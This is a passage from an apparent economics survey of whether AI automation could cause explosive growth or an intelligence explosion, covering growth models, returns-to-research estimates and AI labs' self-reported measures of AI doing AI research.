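| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains are too large and global coordination is too hard |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | Unlikely | Energy use is about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Even a slow transition should take 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
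| AI is too unreliable to deploy widely | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past US estimates show no consistent bias |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | Adding machine workers could be enough |
| People prefer goods and services from people | Very unlikely | Output could still rise many times over |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them let investment replace labor in general |
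| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", a 33 to 66 percent chance, if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks. They consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Although each of the nine objections is improbable, together they can still reduce the odds to about even. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them held would be between 9 and 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true chance is higher because the objections tend to hold or fail together. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very good at getting around obstacles, several of the objections will fail.

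Their case on regulation is weaker than the rating implies. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, yet the technology had spread by the 1840s. But a country can keep a technology out of its own hospitals and courts more easily than it can keep it from foreigners. Nuclear power seems a closer comparison, but they set it aside, arguing that AI would be worth far more.

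The sunlight figures also show how much room there is for growth, but not how fast it could happen. Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output by 100 in less than 18 years, and power plants and factories would have to keep up. The nearest precedent cited is China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent and peaked at around 15.

### How far short of 100 percent the loop still works

Suppose people must always do a share f of all tasks, and other tasks are poor replacements for these. The loop then eventually stops, because the remaining human tasks limit output however many machines there are. The limit can still be very high. If machines do everything else at almost no cost, output can rise by a factor of

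(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, ten times as many of them can work on each one, so output rises at least tenfold. The easier it is to replace one task with another, the larger the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate these factors:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 128 |
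| 10% | 32 | about 3,200 |
| 5% | 89 | about 36,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.33 pessimistic, since most estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the US economy lie between 0.45 and 0.87. But those estimates cover capital and labor as a whole and may not apply to individual tasks. The factors also assume unlimited machine work. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if AI made only ten times as much work available for each automated task, output could rise at most tenfold. They also calculate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

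A one-time gain produces fast growth only if it arrives quickly. An eightfold rise in output takes eight years at 30 percent a year, but spread over 50 years it adds only about 4 percent a year. This dependence on speed is the main weakness of the argument from partial automation, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as their least robust argument.

Growth can also continue indefinitely even if automation is never complete. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Output per person then grows at that fraction divided by (1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year supports 2 percent growth, and automating 5 percent supports 10 percent. Wages rise with output, and labor keeps a positive share of income. But the economy has to invest enough to build all the necessary machines, so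 their price still limits how fast it can grow.

### GATE: investment that pays for automation

So far both the share of tasks that machines can do and the price of a machine worker have come from outside the calculation. Epoch AI built a model in which both depend on investment, and described it in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It works in a cycle:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on better hardware and software. Together these determine the supply of "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for improvements in software.
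2. Some of this compute goes into training AI systems. Past a threshold, every tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.
3. The rest runs the trained systems, which work as "digital workers" on the automated tasks.
4. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to give households the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, and tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Total factor productivity stays constant, so growth comes from accumulating digital workers and capital. As automation approaches 100 percent, the economy behaves more and more like Y = B × K, where output is proportional to capital.

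*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), an Epoch newsletter post, reports the main results. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. In a more cautious version, developers underinvest in research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks never find others. Growth in that version was still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, and it became explosive around full automation.

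Automating 30 percent of tasks would not support 20 percent growth for long. With the default elasticity of about 0.6, the formula for partial automation implies that it could raise the economy's effective labor at most about 2.5 times, a gain that 20 percent growth would use up in about five years. Growth is that fast because AI is quickly taking over new tasks, which requires enormous investment. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while Potlogea and Ho put the largest existing commitments at around $500 billion. They attribute the model's high figure to the size of the world's wages, about $50 trillion a year, which would make reaching full automation sooner worth a huge investment. Even when the model includes cautious investors and underinvestment in research, AI investment is 15 percent of world output.

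Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they cannot pin down its cause. The gap is at least as much a reason to distrust the growth figures, which depend on investment that nobody has made. They call the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also note that the model omits some factors that would slow growth (the slow spread of new technology and the difficulty of building robots) and others that would speed it up (TFP growth and the possibility that AI improves its own software very rapidly).

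The claim that the acceleration survives many changes of assumption needs a qualification, because full automation is eventually possible in every version of the model. In the cautious version, investors believe there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, but the equations guarantee that it will not. The simulations can therefore show how an economy might behave on the way to full automation, but they are not evidence that it will get there.

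## Machines that do research: the ideas loop

Research makes machine workers cheaper, which speeds up the investment loop. Most of the calculations so far included that research only as a steady rate of progress or a falling price. If machines also do the research, better machines find the ideas used to build even better ones. Economists study this second loop with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why growth had not sped up in the twentieth century, even though far more people were doing research.

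### Jones's equation, exponent by exponent

new ideas per year = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

E is research effort, which for Jones means the number of researchers. A is the stock of existing ideas, measured by the level of technology. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the output of new ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.7, doubling them yields only 62 percent more ideas, because some researchers duplicate what others are doing. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

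The exponent on A combines two effects. Old ideas help people find new ones, as calculus helped physicists, but the easiest discoveries also come first, leaving harder ones for later researchers. If β (beta) is 0, the help is so strong that a fixed number of researchers raises technology by a fixed percentage every year. Jones rejected that case because it implies that a larger research force brings permanently faster growth. If β is 1, the two effects cancel, and a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

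Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = δ × E^λ / A^β

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8. Each time technology doubles, the denominator rises by a factor of 1.74, so the same researchers now produce growth 43 percent slower than before. To keep growth where it was, the economy needs 74 percent more of them. In general, steady growth obeys

growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ/β

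The ratio r is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. In this example it is 1.25. To sustain TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year, which supports 2 percent income growth in the Solow model, the research force would then have to double about every 65 years. If r were one third, it would have to double every 17 or 18 years.

Moving more people into research speeds up growth only temporarily. If a country doubles the share of its workers who do research, technology eventually reaches about 2.4 times the level it would have had, but its growth falls back to the pace that population growth allows. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which joins Jones's equation to a Solow economy, finds that saving and research spending also mainly change levels, while population growth drives the long-run rate. This is bad news for countries whose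 populations are about to shrink. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy notes that slowing population growth and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas could together bring economic growth almost to a halt over the next century or two, while machines able to do an inventor's work would push growth toward a singularity, and asks whether there is a middle way.

### When machines supply the effort

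Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows a common approach and writes their research effort as

E = C × A

where C is the amount of computing hardware and A is now the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Putting this into the growth equation gives

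growth rate of software = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If software doubles while the chips stay constant, research effort also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the next ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with every doubling, even without any growth in chips or people. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, it fades.

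The table starts each case with a first doubling that takes one year, with λ = 1 throughout.

| | r = 1.25 (β = 0.8) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.8 (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 19% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |
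| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 years | never | never |

In the left column, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the length of the first. All three columns contain the same feedback loop, in which AI improves the AI that does the research, and differ only in their exponents.

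Just above the threshold, progress accelerates slowly. With β = 0.98, each doubling takes 1.4 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 73 years in total. Below the threshold, progress can still be rapid if the stock of chips grows. With β = 1.25 and 10 percent more chips every year, software efficiency settles at 40 percent growth a year, because each improvement brings further ones. This growth is exponential, so its rate stays constant, and it lasts only while the stock of chips keeps growing.

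A similar loop existed before machines could do research. Ord describes work by Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the world's population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, better technology supported more people, more people had more ideas, and growth accelerated toward infinity. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI would restore it by adding copies of software instead of people.

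*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the software version in the same two steps. Better and faster AI expands the research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI. The paper also describes two frictions that the formula above leaves out. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and they need data to train on. If either grows too slowly, doubling the number of AI researchers will not double research effort.

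*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition that also covers partial automation. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research (r), the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. With full automation, the simple model sets the last two numbers to 1, so the condition is just that r is above 1. If people still do much of the work, a 1 percent gain in capabilities might raise research effort by only half a percent. With r = 1.25 and the third number still at 1, the product is then about 0.63 and the loop fades. To sustain it, r would have to exceed 2.

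### More researchers or better ones

In the formula, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT model. The paper therefore divides progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Gains in efficiency are like adding automated researchers, and gains in capability let those researchers do new tasks.

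Ord makes a related point with the opposite implication. A model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", an enormous number of equally able workers whose intelligence doesn't grow. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence. Until AI matches the best human researchers, the simple loop is too fast, because adding copies won't make up for what none of them can do. After that, it may be too slow.

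### Some of the research, more of it, or all of it

Aghion, Jones and Jones had already examined what happens before automation is complete. In their model, a discovery takes many steps, each done by a person or a machine, and doing more of one step is a poor substitute for doing another.

If machines do a fixed share of the steps, people remain the scarce input however cheap the machines become. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and machines doing half the steps at almost no cost, research effort is at most four times what the same people could do alone. At r = 1.25, the level of technology would eventually be nearly six times as high as without machines. Growth would then return to its old rate, which depends on how fast the number of human researchers grows.

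As in production, the outcome changes if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human steps every year. If the fraction is 1 percent a year and the elasticity is again 0.5, the effective research force grows by 2 percent a year and technology by 2.5 percent, without any additional researchers. Growth neither halts nor explodes, which is one answer to Clancy's question about a middle way. Computers and gene sequencers took over research steps long before language models did, so automation may already account for some of the familiar 2 percent growth.

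When every step of research is automated, research effort depends on the number of machines, which depends on investment. Better technology raises output, and part of that output buys more machines to do research. In the simplest version, capital grows in proportion to technology, and the condition from the software loop applies with λ = 1, so growth explodes if β is below 1. Aghion and colleagues also found that a singularity is possible while people still do part of the work, if the steps have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so that a large amount of one can always make up for a shortage of another.

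They also considered how AI could slow growth or even end it. Companies invest in research because they expect to profit from their inventions for some years. If AI makes it easier for rivals to take those profits, and some steps in research still need people, companies may pay for fewer human researchers. The equations for r leave out these incentives.

### Several research sectors and a loop through the economy

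Software is only one factor in how much work AI can do. Chip designers also use AI, as do laboratories outside computing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models these links as a network of research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

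Two channels drive the growth. In the technological channel, better algorithms and better chips both increase the supply of AI workers, who do part of the research on algorithms, chips and everything else. In the economic channel, more technology and more AI workers raise output, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. Either channel may be too weak by itself to make growth explosive, but growth becomes explosive if together they overcome the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

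To find out whether links between sectors can make growth explode, economists put them into a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's technology eventually rises when another's rises by 1 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in software leads to a further 0.6 percent gain in software and a 0.6 percent gain in chips, and that a 1 percent gain in chips does the same. Gains in either sector alone would fade, because each round would add only 0.6 times as much as the last. But if both sectors start with a 1 percent gain, both gain 1.2 percent in the next round and 1.44 percent in the one after. The number 1.2 is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains multiply in each round once they have spread through the whole network. Growth explodes if this number is above 1, but if it is below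 1, each round adds less and growth settles at a steady rate.

A simplified version of their economy shows what goes into that number. Let machines do a share f of the tasks in every sector, keep the number of people constant, and set the elasticity between tasks at 1. A 1 percent increase in AI workers then raises research effort everywhere by f percent. Software improves by f × r_s percent and chips by f × r_h percent, where r_s and r_h are the returns to research in those two sectors. Output rises by f × (1 + r_g/(1−a)) percent after ordinary capital catches up, where r_g is the return to research in the rest of the economy and a is capital's share of income. Better software, better chips and more money for chips all add AI workers, so each round multiplies the original gain by

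f × (1 + r_s + r_h + r_g/(1−a))

A small f can be enough because the terms add up, so no single return has to exceed 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

They filled in the full condition with published estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find in each field, plus labor's share of income. If automation proceeds equally in all sectors, the threshold is 13 percent of tasks. In the simplified formula, that threshold would require the bracket to equal almost 8. Chips contribute a great deal, because diminishing returns in hardware research have historically been much weaker than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring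 on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another 5 percent removes any limit on growth. This happens because each round of gains leads to another. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is twice the first round. If each adds nine tenths as much, the total is ten times the first, and if each adds just as much, the total grows without limit.

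### A singularity within six years, on paper

The same paper simulates an economy, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes infinite within six years. Fully automating software research brings in the whole of r_s, while the 5 percent brings in only a twentieth of each of the other terms. If r_s were exactly 1, the software loop alone would produce exponential growth, and even slight automation elsewhere would make growth explosive.

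The result depends on several assumptions:

- Tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so scarce human work never becomes a ceiling. If machines do 13 percent of tasks and their number rises a thousandfold, total work done rises about 2.5 times, and it keeps rising as machines multiply. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many machines could raise it by only 32 percent.
- Returns to research stay where past data put them, although the software and chips in question would be far beyond anything in the data.
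- The share of tasks that AI can do enters as a number that the user chooses. The simulation starts with AI that does all software research and does not explain how or when such AI arrives.
- Physical limits on building chips and data centers play no part.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In their column, they call the six-year figure an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks, which they analyze separately in the paper. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinity, and describe their conclusion as "a statement about possibility".

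The 13 percent threshold for a singularity is not comparable with modest estimates such as Acemoglu's, because they measure different things. Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, but he counts a task as affected when AI saves about a quarter of its labor cost, and he leaves research out. Davidson and colleagues include research, and they count a task as automated when AI workers do it without people, in quantities that grow with every new chip. An economy could therefore pass 13 percent on Acemoglu's count and still be far from the threshold.

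### What infinity in a model means

Using these models doesn't require believing in infinite output, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. He compares them with models of exponential growth, which describe the early spread of bacteria in a dish very well but fail when the dish is full. Similarly, someone who uses an accelerating curve is claiming that it fits better than a steady exponential for some period, and that the model explains why.

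How much growth occurs before the curve stops fitting depends on how far technology can improve. In the left column of the table above, software with room for ten more doublings would use it up in 5.8 years, three quarters of the way to the supposed singularity. Growth would stop accelerating there, but software would be a thousand times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include such a ceiling in their model, so growth never becomes infinite. The result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and the distance to the limits of efficient computing. They estimate a 60 percent chance of an explosion that fits more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year.

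Ord's main objection is that the equations treat feedback as instantaneous, as if an improved AI started helping with the next improvement the moment it was discovered. In practice, someone first has to train it, test it and put it to work. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity needs infinitely many trips in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink toward zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 meets this condition. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then work twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take only four years in total. But if a trip can never take less than, say, a month, there is no singularity, however large the improvement on each trip.

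Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same result with a continuous equation in which research effort depends on the AI of some months earlier. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, but progress can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If AI had improved tenfold by some date, it would have improved a hundredfold about six months later, ten-thousandfold after about a year and a hundred-million-fold after about a year and a half. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger against the word "singularity" than against very rapid progress. Li and colleagues also caution that their proof does not cover a system in which part of the feedback is immediate, and some improvements, such as better instructions for an existing model, take effect within hours.

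### Random breakthroughs and uncertain dates

Real improvements come in lumps and at irregular times, while a smooth equation gives a single date for its singularity. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that rises as AI gets better. The randomness affects the date of an explosion but not the condition for one. If r is above 1, infinitely many improvements are certain to arrive in finite time, and if r is 1 or less, this never happens.

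Li and colleagues use values from Chan and colleagues as an illustration, with the first doubling expected to take 4.5 months and each later one about 24 percent less time than the one before. If each improvement doubles capability, the explosion is expected in 19 months, with a 5 percent chance that it comes within 10 months and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 32. Progress in many small steps would narrow the range, because early and late improvements would average out. Li and colleagues stress that none of these dates is a forecast of AI development.

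Forecasts of the event's date don't become proportionally more accurate as it approaches. The process looks the same at every stage, only faster, so the typical error of the best possible forecast stays at 37 percent of the expected remaining time. If a measure takes twelve months to prepare, a government would have to begin while AI capability still took at least 5.6 months to double to be 95 percent sure of having it in place in time. In the example, capability takes only 4.5 months to double at the start, so it would already be too late to be that sure.

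Detection is slow as well. According to an approximate formula in the paper, an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows how fast they used to arrive needs about eight doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent risk of error. By then, only about two of the original 19 months are expected to remain. Smaller and more frequent improvements would give an earlier warning, but real observers know less than this one.

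All of these calculations treat r as known. Li and colleagues also let it vary over a range that reflects the uncertainty in its estimates, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the explosion is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r barely above 1, and they make the average wait infinite, even though an explosion is certain in each of those cases. A slightly lower r could delay the explosion by decades, compared with a year or so for bad luck in the timing of discoveries.

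## How strong is the research loop today?

With research fully automated, the software loop accelerates by itself only if r, the return to research, is above 1. In the economy as a whole, r has been much lower. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the growth of US research effort with the productivity growth it produced. With λ set to 1, they estimated that β, the exponent that measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is about 3.1. That makes r about 0.32, so doubling TFP takes 8.6 times the research effort. If machines took over all research and ideas kept getting harder to find at that rate, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the one before.

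That average hides large differences between fields. Returns to research can be high enough to drive a loop even where ideas are getting harder to find, as they are in chips. Bloom and colleagues also found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was about 5.

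### Estimates of r for software

The parameter r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period in which both grow steadily. Software is more efficient if it needs less computing for the same result. If training a language model of fixed quality takes a third as much computing each year as the year before, and research effort triples each year, r is 1.

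Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated it for several areas of AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for two in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI lists these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own.

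| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

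All the estimates are well above the figure for the whole economy, and most of the ranges include 1. The narrowest range comes from chess, the field least like modern AI research.

Both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Researchers infer software efficiency from the progress that extra computing doesn't explain, much as economists infer TFP. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the scale of training. That factor amounts to about 9 percent a year, while the falling price of running open models implies gains of 220 percent a year. If only the scale-independent part counts, as it might for a software loop with a fixed stock of chips, r drops to about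 0.1. However, developers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year, and they might have found other methods if the supply had been fixed.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Several estimates count only staff, although by one estimate experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to estimate how well one can replace the other. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution. If neither can replace the other, additional AI researchers would have to wait for chips, even if r were above 1.

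### A loop as a chain of elasticities

Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and eight other economists try to separate these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They draw AI progress as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. The number on each arrow is an elasticity. Two loops matter most. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find new algorithms.

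The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one very weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. The strengths of separate loops add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the output of new improvements by 0.4 percent. The gain also makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises the output of improvements by 0.2 percent. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows unless people or chips are added. If each percent of capability raised output by 0.35 percent instead, the total would be 1.1, and progress would keep accelerating without adding either.

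The links in the research loop can also weaken over time. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that process eventually needed no computing, training would become only twice as efficient. The economists call such a limited burst of progress a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others.

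They also separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. Narrow capabilities can improve very quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in code and much of mathematics. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while its value to a hospital or a building firm grew no faster than before. The economists think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though a system built to score well on benchmarks might find methods that help elsewhere.

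### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

To put numbers on the graph, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computing used to train a model has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency raises the score by the same amount. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Progress then sustains its own acceleration only if every doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. Each 4.5-point rise in the index must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point with continuous compounding.

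One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI sped up programmers at all. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain in output.

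The economists think 4 is very likely too high, and the gain in total research effort is smaller still because a laboratory also needs chips. But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest point, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would already be enough. With the chess figure of 0.83, it rises to almost 19 percent. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

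The paper also gives a second way to estimate the missing number. Older estimates imply that one more index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more computing for running AI researchers. The gain in research effort is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running them. For a 15 percent gain, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers, and all of it if the lowest estimate is right. The economists think the share is still low, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

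No laboratory publishes that share. Outsiders also don't know how much computing went into training most models since 2024, or how laboratories divide their spending between staff and experiments. To estimate the share, the economists would ideally run a randomized trial of how much a better model raises researchers' productivity. They also want to know how well chips can replace researchers. Randomly varying how many chips and staff each team gets would be expensive, so they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

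### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli needs less information from the laboratories because he calculates from growth rates that outsiders can estimate. In his model, efficiency and capability (here the share of research tasks that AI can do) each have their own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

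The efficiency condition barely holds. Each year, AI of a given quality becomes about 2.5 times as efficient, while staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He then assumes that the work in AI research is split between short and long tasks in the same proportions as in METR's test suite. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

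Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent only the capability condition held, so efficiency was usually the obstacle. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The speed of efficiency gains matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

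Small changes can push the efficiency return below 1. Tadepalli divides by the growth of staff, but if research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, his 1.07 would become 0.84. His capability figure also looks too generous. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of its models rose from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later, or three doublings. If his rule had held over that year, AI would have taken over about 94 percent of the work that still needed people. Anthropic's own account of who does its research is very different, though the comparison is rough because AI may be able to do work that a laboratory has not yet handed over.

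### What the laboratories report about themselves

*Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic, sorts the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has taken it over. By its ratings, Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation.

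Other self-reported figures are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standing test, Claude rewrites a small training program to run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is the narrow kind of capability, because the goal is fixed and the result can be checked by timing the program.

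The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, then asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. Because the company picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows improvement between models but does not show that Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's.

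Staff surveys have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey was little evidence of the level of risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers, although they believed it had made them faster.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step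 in. Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how long the agents ran, which is an input to research. It would mean that OpenAI's research workforce had quadrupled only if an agent's workday produced as much as a person's.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam objected to the larger claims. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that is already speeding up. Fortune (2026) also quotes OpenAI admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors).

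### An outside look at Anthropic

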